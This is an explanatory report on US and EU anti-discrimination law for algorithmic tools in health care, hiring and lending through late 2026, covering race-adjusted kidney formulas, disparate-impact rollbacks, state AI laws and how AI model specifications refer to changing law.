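On July 16, 2026, the eCFR still printed section 92.210 unchanged. That alone is weak evidence that the section remains in force, because the eCFR also still printed the vacated provisions. A reader has to check the section against the court's list of what it vacated.

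The judgment can affect what section 92.210 means without changing any of its words. The section forbids discrimination on the basis of "sex", but the definition of that term is in section 92.101, where the court vacated the entry for gender identity. If a hospital's software gave patients lower priority because they are transgender, a patient could no longer rely on that entry and would have to argue from the statute itself or from a surviving entry, such as the one for sex stereotypes. If the software instead gave lower priority to pregnant patients, the regulation would apply as written, because the entry for pregnancy is still valid.

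Another surviving provision requires covered entities to have a qualified human translator review any machine translation of text that is critical to a person's rights or benefits. An insurer therefore can't have its chatbot translate a denial letter into Spanish and send it without that review.

### A kidney test with and without race

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A formula turns the creatinine level into an estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, which is roughly the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function.

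The formula that many laboratories adopted after 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the data behind it, Black participants had higher measured kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. A 2021 version dropped race. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, the two formulas are:

2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, × 1.159 if Black

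2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For example, a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 2.5 might be treated at a hospital whose software prompts doctors to refer patients to a kidney specialist when eGFR falls below 30, a common threshold in guidelines.

| Formula and entry | eGFR | Does the software prompt a referral? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, "Black" | 31.2 | No |
| 2009, "non-Black" | 26.9 | Yes |
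| 2021, no entry for race | 28.7 | Yes |

With the 2009 formula, the man's referral depends on which box the staff tick. The same is true of any patient whose eGFR without the multiplier is between about 25.9 and 30. The HHS Office for Civil Rights says in its letter that the race-adjusted formula has led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. Because this information is public, the office expects covered entities to act on it.

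Section 92.210 doesn't ban the 2009 formula, and a chatbot that told a doctor otherwise would be wrong. According to the letter, a hospital that keeps the formula must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients marked "Black" don't lose referrals they would have received if marked "non-Black". In this example, the software would have to prompt a referral for the man based on the 26.9. The multiplier would then have no effect on referrals, so the hospital might as well switch to the 2021 formula, as the letter also suggests.

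Switching formulas disadvantages some patients. If a non-Black man of the same age has a creatinine level of 2.4, his estimate rises from 28.3 under the old formula to 30.1 under the new one, and the software stops prompting a referral. A careful hospital would have doctors review patients near the threshold instead of relying on the software when the formulas differ by only two points.

The 2021 formula no longer uses race, but it still uses age and sex, so it also stays on the hospital's list of tools under paragraph (b), and the hospital still has a duty to examine it. A 60-year-old woman with a creatinine level of 2.5 gets an eGFR of 21.5, compared with the man's 28.7. The usual explanation is that women on average have less muscle and produce less creatinine, so the same blood level suggests weaker kidney function. The hospital should record this clinical reason for the difference.

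The hospital also has to find every place that still uses the old formula. The laboratory system may have switched years ago while a drug-dosing program or a referral alert still calculates its own value. A language model that helps doctors summarize records may also use the old formula, because its training text probably includes many pages that present the 2009 formula as standard. The hospital can instruct the model to report the laboratory's value and never calculate its own.

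For tools whose inputs the vendor won't disclose, the letter suggests testing whether the output changes with the trait. This test suits language models, since they have no fixed list of inputs and read a patient's race or age from the notes. Staff can run the same case twice, changing only the patient's race, and compare the advice. They would need many cases and repeated runs, because a model's answers also vary by chance.

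Human review is another of the letter's suggestions, and it can change many results. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records from a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization. In Texas the software approved 62 percent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. The essay doesn't connect those reversals to any protected trait, so the figures are evidence about error in general, not about discrimination.

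### The federal label that expires on December 28

To comply with section 92.210, a hospital needs to know what goes into its software. Since the start of 2025 a separate federal rule has required many vendors to provide that information, but HHS has now repealed the requirement.

The rule, known as HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. Under HTI-1, a developer that supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. They include who built and funded the tool, the data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS,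 a health technology association, shows that developers also had to disclose whether the tool used specific demographic data. Paragraph (b) requires hospitals to find out much the same thing.

HTI-1 applies to developers of certified software, while section 92.210 applies to hospitals and insurers, whether or not the tools they use are certified. HTI-1 required disclosure and risk management but did not itself forbid discrimination.

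ONC proposed to remove the model cards in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The proposal, which Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) summarized in January, would have eliminated 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revised seven. The final rule, released on October 26, eliminates only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). It does remove the model cards. A chatbot that learned about HTI-5 from articles on the proposal would be right about the model cards but wrong about at least 20 other criteria.

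The repeal hasn't taken effect yet. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, with three of the rule's instructions taking effect on January 1. In early December, the accurate answer is that the model-card requirement still applies but will end soon.

Nonalgorithmic reports ONC's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the cards were meant for the hospital staff who buy and oversee software.

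The commenters have the better argument on section 92.210. ONC defends the repeal partly by pointing to the nondiscrimination rule, but hospitals need information from vendors to comply with that rule, and the cards were a standard way to get it. A large hospital can demand the same details in its contracts, but a small clinic has less bargaining power. HHS might take that into account, since it considers a provider's size and whether the developer supplied information about the product. So even though the text of section 92.210 stays the same, the repeal could make the duty harder to carry out and reduce what HHS can reasonably expect.

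### Recording the law in pieces

A developer or hospital needs a separate record for each provision and each protected trait, with the legal basis for each, because a court has voided only part of the 2024 rule. A model specification that required following the whole rule would include the voided text. Telling the model to disregard the rule would be worse, since that would discard section 92.210 along with protections for race, age and disability.

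The legal basis matters because Section 1557 borrows its prohibitions from four older laws: Title VI of the Civil Rights Act (race, color and national origin), Title IX (sex), the Age Discrimination Act (age) and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act (disability). When the Supreme Court interpreted Title IX in June 2026, someone maintaining these records would have needed to review every entry on sex but not those on race.

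Here is what four such records might look like in early December 2026.

| Provision | Protected trait | Legal basis | Status | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 CFR 92.210(b) and (c): identify tools and reduce risk | Race | Section 1557, through Title VI | In force | Compliance due since May 1, 2025; text checked as of July 16, 2026 | eCFR; Federal Register |
| 45 CFR 92.210(a): no discrimination through tools | Sex, as applied to gender identity | Section 1557, through Title IX | Section in force, but the definition naming gender identity is void; claims under the statute disputed | October 22, 2025 | U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi |
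| 45 CFR 92.207(b)(4): no blanket exclusion of transition-related care | Sex, as applied to gender identity | Section 1557, through Title IX | Vacated | October 22, 2025 | U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi |
| 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11): model cards for predictive tools | None | ONC certification program | In force, with a final repeal pending | Ends December 28, 2026 | GAO; Nonalgorithmic |

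The first two records concern the same section but need different answers. A single entry reading "92.210: in force" would be accurate about the text but could lead a chatbot to tell a transgender patient that the regulation expressly protects them. An entry reading "gender identity: vacated" could lead it to make the opposite mistake and say that the patient has no federal claim at all.

The date column has to hold more than one kind of date, because a rule's publication date, effective date, compliance deadline and the date someone last checked the text can all be different. A chatbot that confuses them will announce changes too early or too late. The first record is based on text from July, so whoever maintains it should check for later amendments before relying on it in December.

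The status column should name the kind of court order, because "vacated" and "enjoined" can protect different people. If the Supreme Court takes up the government's October 2026 petition and ends universal vacatur, a search for "vacated" would find the entries that need a lawyer's attention, which wouldn't include the record for race under section 92.210.

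## When federal and state law point in opposite directions

All four sample records concern federal law. States regulate discrimination too, and several have kept or extended duties that federal agencies have been dropping since 2025. An employer in New Jersey that uses software to rank job applicants now deals with a federal agency that has stopped pursuing one kind of discrimination claim and a state agency that has just written a detailed rule on such claims.

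### Conflict and difference

Two laws conflict when one forbids what the other requires. If a state ordered lenders to make a tenth of their loans to women while a federal statute barred them from considering an applicant's sex, a lender couldn't obey both. If one law requires something the other permits, they differ but don't conflict. Illinois, for example, requires employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring. Federal law has no such general requirement but doesn't forbid the notice, so an employer that sends it obeys both.

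If federal and state law differ only in strictness, someone writing instructions for an AI system can fairly easily satisfy both by following the stricter rule. But if the laws conflict, no instruction can satisfy both, and the company has to choose which law to risk breaking until a court decides whether federal law displaces the state's (preemption).

Congress wrote a version of this distinction into the civil rights statutes. Title VII, the employment discrimination law, overrides a state law only if that law requires or permits something Title VII forbids. The Fair Housing Act has a similar clause. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers all lending, overrides only inconsistent state laws, and the agency that administers it may not declare a state law inconsistent if that law gives applicants greater protection. A state law that is stricter than the federal one can therefore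 usually remain in force.

Courts sometimes displace a state law even when a company could obey both it and federal law, because they think the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. So a company facing two laws that merely differ can comply with both today, but the state law may not survive a lawsuit.

### What Executive Order 14281 could and couldn't change

The sharpest disagreement is over disparate impact, a theory of discrimination that doesn't depend on intent. It comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. The requirements kept out far more Black than white applicants, and the company couldn't show that they had much to do with the work. The Court held that the requirements violated Title VII even if the company hadn't meant to discriminate.

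Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to include the disparate-impact theory, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. Under the amendment, a worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

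On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) says the order directs all agencies to deprioritize enforcement of disparate-impact liability and instructs the attorney general to repeal or amend regulations that apply it to recipients of federal money. The attorney general must also determine whether federal authority preempts state disparate-impact laws, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

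The order left the 1991 amendment in place, since only Congress can repeal it. But in September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff in an internal memo to close pending charges that relied on disparate impact alone. Employers can still be sued, because workers can get a right-to-sue notice from the EEOC and bring the same claim in court.

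State officials can also still enforce their own laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on housing, lending, employment, education and health care. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) describes the guidance as a promise to keep enforcing civil rights protections. A chatbot that told an employer in one of those states that the president had abolished disparate impact would be wrong about both federal and state law.

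### Lending after the change to Regulation B

The order had more effect on lending, where the theory rested on a regulation instead of explicit words in the statute. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over the regulation in 2011, proposed removing the test in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged.

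The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), inserts a sentence that begins "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A lender that uses a neutral-looking criterion now violates the rule only if it designed or applied the criterion as a proxy, intending to help or hurt people with a protected trait. For example, a lender that used ZIP codes to avoid Black borrowers would violate the rule, but a lender whose credit model happened to give Black borrowers lower scores would not, even if it could have used an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

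The CFPB's argument is mostly about wording. Title VII forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. These phrases refer to results, and the Supreme Court relied on such language when it held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. ECOA has no such phrase and bars discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits.

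Opponents had a good counterexample in the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers mortgages. Like ECOA, it has no phrase about results, but the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replied that this part is next to an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination counted, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption. Opponents also cited a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at "the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB gives committee reports little weight when the statute's words seem plain.

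Both readings are defensible, and judges won't defer to the CFPB's reading, because the Supreme Court told them in 2024 to interpret statutes for themselves. The CFPB counts two appeals courts that have read ECOA to allow disparate-impact liability, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed that ECOA allows it without deciding the question. The CFPB cites no appeals court that has held the opposite, but argues that the existing decisions barely examined the statute's text.

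The rule's effect depends on the type of loan. A mortgage falls under both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act, so an unjustified disparate impact can still violate federal law. A credit card generally falls under ECOA alone, so the rule removes the federal claim unless a court rejects the CFPB's reading. Congress left rulemaking for many car dealers to the Federal Reserve Board, so the CFPB couldn't change the regulation that governs their loans. An instruction telling a bank's AI system that "disparate impact no longer applies to lending" would be wrong for mortgages and disputed for credit cards.

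The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a "special purpose credit program." Previously, they could run these programs for groups such as Black or female borrowers who would otherwise have trouble getting a loan. If a state merely encouraged such programs, a lender could comply with both laws by ending its own. If a state required them, the two laws might conflict, but that is uncertain because the new prohibition doesn't apply to credit programs that state law expressly authorizes for economically disadvantaged people.

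The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and two lawsuits seek to overturn it. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two fair-lending consultancies filed the first in Washington, DC, on May 27. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call the rule arbitrary and contrary to ECOA, and also challenge the appointment of the CFPB's acting director. They object to the new gap between ECOA and the Fair Housing Act and ask the court to vacate the rule, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on October 29, according to their lawyers' announcement, Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of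 Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

Outside mortgage lending, lenders that want to keep checking for disparate impact often don't know their applicants' race, so they estimate it from other data, a method called proxy analysis. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could continue doing this, partly because other federal laws and state laws still require attention to unequal effects. The CFPB declined, saying it had "neither the authority nor expertise" to tell lenders how to comply with those other laws. The new text doesn't forbid proxy analysis, though cautious lenders would have preferred explicit confirmation that it is allowed.

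### A hiring tool with a ratio of 0.70

Suppose an employer uses software to decide which applicants get an interview. It selects 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women. The selection rates are 50 percent and 35 percent, and dividing the lower by the higher gives a ratio of 0.70.

Under the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb adopted in 1978, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. To meet it, the software would have to select ten more women, raising their rate to 40 percent. Sample size also matters. With 200 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large well under 1 percent of the time. If the software had selected 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio would also be 0.70, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

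A ratio below 0.80 gives the employer a reason to find out why the rates differ, but being above or below that threshold doesn't determine whether the tool is legal. Even if an agency withdrew the guideline, the employer would still have to justify the gap once a worker proved disparate impact under the 1991 amendment.

The quickest way to fix the number, lowering the software's cutoff score for women until ten more pass, is illegal. The same 1991 law forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that did this to avoid a disparate-impact claim would give rejected men a claim of intentional discrimination.

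The employer can instead change the tool for everybody. Suppose the software deducts points for gaps in work history, which affects more women, and the employer finds that the gaps don't predict performance. Without this criterion, the tool might select 92 men and 78 women. It still picks 170 people, but the rates are now 46 and 39 percent and the ratio is 0.85. The employer could also keep the criterion if it can show that an unbroken work history matters for the job and that no alternative that is less discriminatory would work as well.

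The table shows how the main laws apply to the original 0.70 result.

| Law or order | What the employer may, must or must not do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, disparate impact | Must justify the practice if a worker proves its impact; may keep it if it is job-related and necessary and no better alternative exists | In force since 1991; the EEOC has stopped pursuing these claims, but workers can sue |
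| Title VII, test scores | Must not adjust scores or cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin | In force since 1991 |
| Executive Order 14281 | No new duty for the employer, because the order instructs federal agencies | Signed April 23, 2025 |
| California's rules on automated decisions in employment | Must justify an adverse impact and keep the system's data for four years; may use evidence of bias testing in its defense | Effective October 1, 2025 |
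| Illinois's amendment on AI in employment | Must not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected trait; must give notice of AI use | Effective January 1, 2026 |
| New Jersey's disparate-impact rule | Must justify the practice, possibly even if the gap is small | Adopted December 15, 2025; an industry lawsuit seeks to block it |

The rules in every row allow the employer to test the tool, look for better criteria and apply the same cutoff to everyone. An employer that does all this, sends the Illinois notice and keeps the California records can use one process nationwide. None of these rules requires the score adjustment that Title VII forbids.

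Dropping a criterion treats every applicant alike, but a problem remains because the employer dropped it after looking at results by sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for the open positions. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination against those who had done well, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit. The Court also wrote that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

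An employer has good reason to check its software on old or trial data before using it on real applicants. Choosing between two equally accurate versions at that stage looks like test design, while throwing out real applicants' results because too many of those selected are men looks much more like New Haven's decision.

Machine learning complicates this further because a developer can penalize unequal selection rates during training. The finished tool never receives an applicant's sex, but its settings reflect what the developer knew about men's and women's results. It isn't clear whether a court would consider this careful design or a disguised adjustment of scores, so a developer that claims its tool is legal everywhere because it "ignores sex" overstates what the law has settled.

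### The lawsuit against New Jersey's rule

The Mortgage Bankers Association, a lenders' trade group, argues that New Jersey has created a real conflict. It sued the state on September 3, 2026. No judge had ruled by the next day, when Romero (2026) reported the suit in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

According to the complaint, a person challenging a lender can use national, state or census figures instead of data about the lender's own applicants. The complaint says the person also doesn't have to show that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. In housing and home lending, the lender must also prove that no less discriminatory method would have achieved its goal. The association says the surest way to avoid liability is to consider race, which ECOA and the Fair Housing Act forbid.

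This falls short of a true conflict. The rule, as the complaint describes it, doesn't require a lender to approve anyone because of race. If a minimum-income requirement has a disparate impact, the lender can defend it or lower it for every applicant. The association also objects to a passage that lets an interest in diversity justify a challenged practice, but a lender can decline to use that justification.

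The association's argument about pressure is stronger. A lender that fears lawsuits over small disparities could quietly adjust its lending to reach the right percentages. Justice Scalia made a similar complaint in *Ricci*, writing that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions "place a racial thumb on the scales". However, Congress wrote those provisions, and the Supreme Court approved disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so it would be odd to say that a state conflicts with federal law by adopting a theory that federal law also contains.

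The association's best argument is therefore the narrower one that the 2015 decision set limits to prevent racial balancing and New Jersey dropped them. A court might strike down the provisions on census data or the burden of proof and leave the rest. Someone maintaining a lender's AI system would then have to record the surviving parts separately, as with the health care rule. Until a court acts, the system should apply the New Jersey rule to New Jersey loans, without any adjustment by race.

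### Colorado's AI law, replaced before it began

Some states have also passed laws about AI itself. In May 2024, Colorado became the first to enact a broad one, the Colorado AI Act. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions in areas such as jobs and health care. The act would have required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The companies using the systems would also have needed risk-management programs and annual impact assessments.

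Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that they failed to agree in their regular 2025 session and only postponed the act to June in a special session. In April 2026 a federal court stayed enforcement. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) reports that the AI company xAI and the Justice Department were both challenging the act's constitutionality.

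On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) summarizes its requirements as transparency, documentation and consumer rights. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination. An employer in Denver whose tool has a ratio of 0.70 will have new paperwork in January, but general discrimination law will determine whether the gap is illegal.

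The new law could take effect on January 1 with nobody able to enforce it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. LawFuel reports that the April stay covers the new law too, until 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction. xAI isn't due to file that request until the state finishes writing its regulations. LawFuel advises preparing for the January date anyway, which is sensible because a company that waits could have as little as two weeks after the ruling.

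These events are easy to summarize misleadingly. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, describes the new bill as repealing much of the act and further delaying its effective date. Ropes & Gray says the 2024 act will never take effect. Both descriptions are fair, but a chatbot that retrieved only the mention of a delay might tell an employer to have its first impact assessment ready by January.

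### Two executive orders on AI

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome. It also tied some federal broadband money to states' AI laws and called for a legislative proposal to preempt many of them. The order can't preempt state law by itself, because preemption requires a statute or a federal rule based on one. A chatbot therefore shouldn't tell a company that the order has released it from state law.

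One part of the order tries to turn a difference between state and federal law into a conflict. It criticizes Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for potentially forcing AI models to produce false results. It then directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". If federal law forbids deception and a state law requires it, a company can't obey both.

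The argument might work against a law that made a chatbot state falsehoods, but it is much weaker against a law about hiring scores. A score is a prediction of who will do well, and an employer that replaces one job-related criterion with another hasn't deceived anybody. An FTC policy statement would also be guidance, so it wouldn't bind the judge who decides the question.

Executive Order 14319, signed on July 23, 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer shouldn't intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that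 distorts answers.

The White House budget office issued the implementing memo, M-26-04, on the same day as the order on state laws. It told agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026, and to put the principles into contracts. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a model card, and must give users a way to report bad outputs. The order that the memo implements lets vendors show compliance by disclosing a system prompt or specification, and agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

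This order binds a developer only through a contract. A company can decline federal business, or sell the government a version with different instructions from its public product. The neutrality principle also doesn't forbid employers from testing a hiring tool for unequal results. A developer that dropped bias testing from every product to win one federal contract would give up protection against lawsuits in several states, even though the order doesn't require dropping the tests.

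### Europe's later deadlines

The European Union left most of its AI Act in place but delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and credit assessment. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, they will now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

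The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. The final regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For those eight months, developers had to prepare for a deadline that would probably move but hadn't yet.

The amendment that delayed the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements left in force the duties that already applied and added two prohibited practices, effective December 2, 2026. It also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An employer that tests the same tool in Dublin and New Jersey faces different deadlines and data rules, but the delay doesn't stop it from meeting the EU's high-risk requirements early.

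### The arguments over the reversals

Supporters of Executive Order 14281 see disparate-impact liability as itself a form of discrimination. The order, as reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, describes the American principle as "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". On this view, making employers and lenders liable for statistical differences between groups pushes them to treat individuals by race. The CFPB adds that lenders may avoid useful new policies because they can't predict the effect on each group, and that the liability could discourage them from using AI models to lend to more people.

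Critics reply that disparate impact catches discrimination that nobody can prove was intentional. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, argues in *Trump’s Executive Order* that the order is based on a misunderstanding of the law. Opponents of the lending rule told the CFPB that disparate impact is especially important for AI-driven credit models. They also complained that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders considering race to avoid liability, and pointed out that credit applicants aren't usually competing for a fixed number of loans.

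The critics are right that intent is hard to prove, because a credit model has no motive and its developer may not know which combinations of data work as a stand-in for race. A law that covers only intentional proxies will miss most such cases. The CFPB accepts this consequence and says Congress chose it. But supporters have identified a real weakness in enforcement based on statistics, because the easiest way for a company to improve a ratio is to adjust scores by race, which Title VII forbids. The 1991 amendment deals with both problems by requiring a justification for unequal results and banning score adjustments.

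The arguments about AI legislation are more practical. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies warned Colorado's original act would drive business out of the state, and that the replacement passed with broad support from both parties. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that European officials wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. That is a good reason for some delay, since a company can't easily build to a standard that doesn't exist. But people screened by AI for jobs or credit wait 16 months longer for the protections.

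The White House supported the neutrality order by citing an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers, which was a real failure of accuracy. Critics worry that officials will call any answer they dislike ideological. That worry is plausible because the order uses one side's ideas as its main example. The next administration could keep the word "neutral" and change the example.

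Comments to the CFPB on its lending rule suggest that the reversals will change large companies' practices less than either side's rhetoric implies. A consumer advocate and several industry commenters said lenders would still have to look for disparate impact because of the Fair Housing Act and state laws, so a national bank will probably keep its testing program. The rule matters most for credit card and small-business borrowers in states without disparate-impact laws, who may now have no claim unless a court rejects the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

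## What published model specifications say about law and jurisdiction

A national bank can hire lawyers to follow New Jersey's rule and the CFPB's, and can change its testing program when either rule changes. The company that built the model behind the bank's chatbot has a harder job because it writes one specification for banks, hospitals and employers in every state and many countries. It can refer to the law in general terms, such as "comply with applicable laws", or copy current legal requirements into its own rules.

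### Referring to the law and copying it

Legislative drafters make the same choice whenever one law incorporates another by reference. A dynamic reference adopts the other law as it changes, while a static reference adopts it as it stood on a particular date. Some states, for example, base their income tax on the federal tax code as of a fixed date, and their legislatures have to vote to adopt later amendments. Other states adopt federal amendments automatically.

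If a statute refers to other law without making clear whether later changes to that law apply, courts look at how the reference is worded. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a 1945 law that gave international organizations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. That immunity was almost complete in 1945, but Congress later narrowed it for foreign governments. The Court held that the organizations' immunity had narrowed too, because the 1945 law referred to a general subject. It contrasted this with a law that cites another statute by title or section number, which normally adopts only the version in force when the citing law was enacted.

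By that logic, "comply with applicable laws" is a dynamic reference. The table shows how three possible instructions to the insurer's chatbot would have worked on two of the dates discussed earlier.

| Instruction | December 1, 2016 | December 1, 2026 | Work needed after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Follow applicable nondiscrimination law." | Right answer, if the model finds the 2016 rule | Right answer, if the model finds the vacatur and the dispute over the statute | Keep the model's legal information current |
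| "Follow 45 CFR part 92 as of December 1, 2016." | Right answer | Wrong answer, because HHS has replaced that text twice | Check the new text and change the date |
| "Tell members that plans may not exclude all transition-related care." | Right from the next plan year | Wrong as a statement about HHS's rules | Rewrite the sentence |

Nobody has to rewrite the general reference when the law reverses, but it works only if the model can find out what the current law is. Unlike a judge, who applies a dynamic reference by looking up the current statute, a model without retrieved documents has to rely on its training text, so its answers may lag behind the law.

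A reference to the law also leaves open what the law means. Kolt and colleagues treat the interpretive method as a separate design decision. Their options include textualism, which stays close to the words, and purposivism, which gives more weight to what lawmakers were trying to achieve. Choosing a method might not settle the meaning here, since *Bostock* and Judge Guirola's opinion both start from the words of a statute and reach different conclusions.

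Copying the law into a rule makes the rule easier to test. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a good rule lets one reader answer a realistic prompt in a way that another reader would recognize as clearly following or breaking the rule. "Tell members that plans may not exclude all transition-related care" meets that standard, while "Follow the law" doesn't, at least where lawyers disagree about the law. But someone would have had to recheck the copied sentence after each of the ten changes in the law's status between 2016 and 2025.

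Copying the statute's words wouldn't have kept the answer the same either, because HHS and the courts kept disagreeing about what the words meant. Only a copied conclusion stays the same, even if it is no longer correct. A developer will usually do better to put the general reference in its specification and the conclusions in dated records that the insurer can edit, like the four sample records for health care rules.

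### OpenAI's rule on law

OpenAI has mostly chosen to refer to the law. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), published on May 8, two days after HHS published its 2024 rule, included the rule "Comply with applicable laws." Under that rule, the model was not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity." OpenAI acknowledged in a note that legality is often more complex and can depend on where the developer and the user are, but the note didn't specify which location should count if they differ.

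OpenAI put a policy about helping lawbreakers under a heading about obeying the law. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, objected that this policy "is not the law, at least in the United States". The objection is a good one. US law lets a person publish an essay urging people to ignore a zoning rule, so a model that refused to help write it would be following a stricter rule than the law.

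On February 12, 2025, OpenAI (2025) dropped "promote" and "facilitate" from the rule but kept the note about jurisdiction. The assistant now "must not engage in illegal activity", which includes producing illegal content and directly taking illegal actions. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), the accompanying announcement, emphasized intellectual freedom but didn't mention the change to this rule.

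The narrower wording makes the model's behavior depend less on legal reversals. Suppose an insurer's benefits manager asks for help drafting a plan booklet that excludes all transition-related care. Under the 2024 wording, the model should refuse if the exclusion is illegal, because drafting the booklet would facilitate it, so the right response depends on the current status of HHS's rule. Under the 2025 wording, the model only has to consider whether the booklet's text or its own act of drafting is illegal. Probably neither is, since Section 1557 binds the insurer, so the model can write the booklet and mention the legal risk.

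OpenAI still restricts some help with crime. The same version tells the model not to give detailed, actionable steps for "illicit" activities, and to refuse tips for getting away with shoplifting. But a new court ruling is much less likely to change the legality of shoplifting than that of a plan exclusion.

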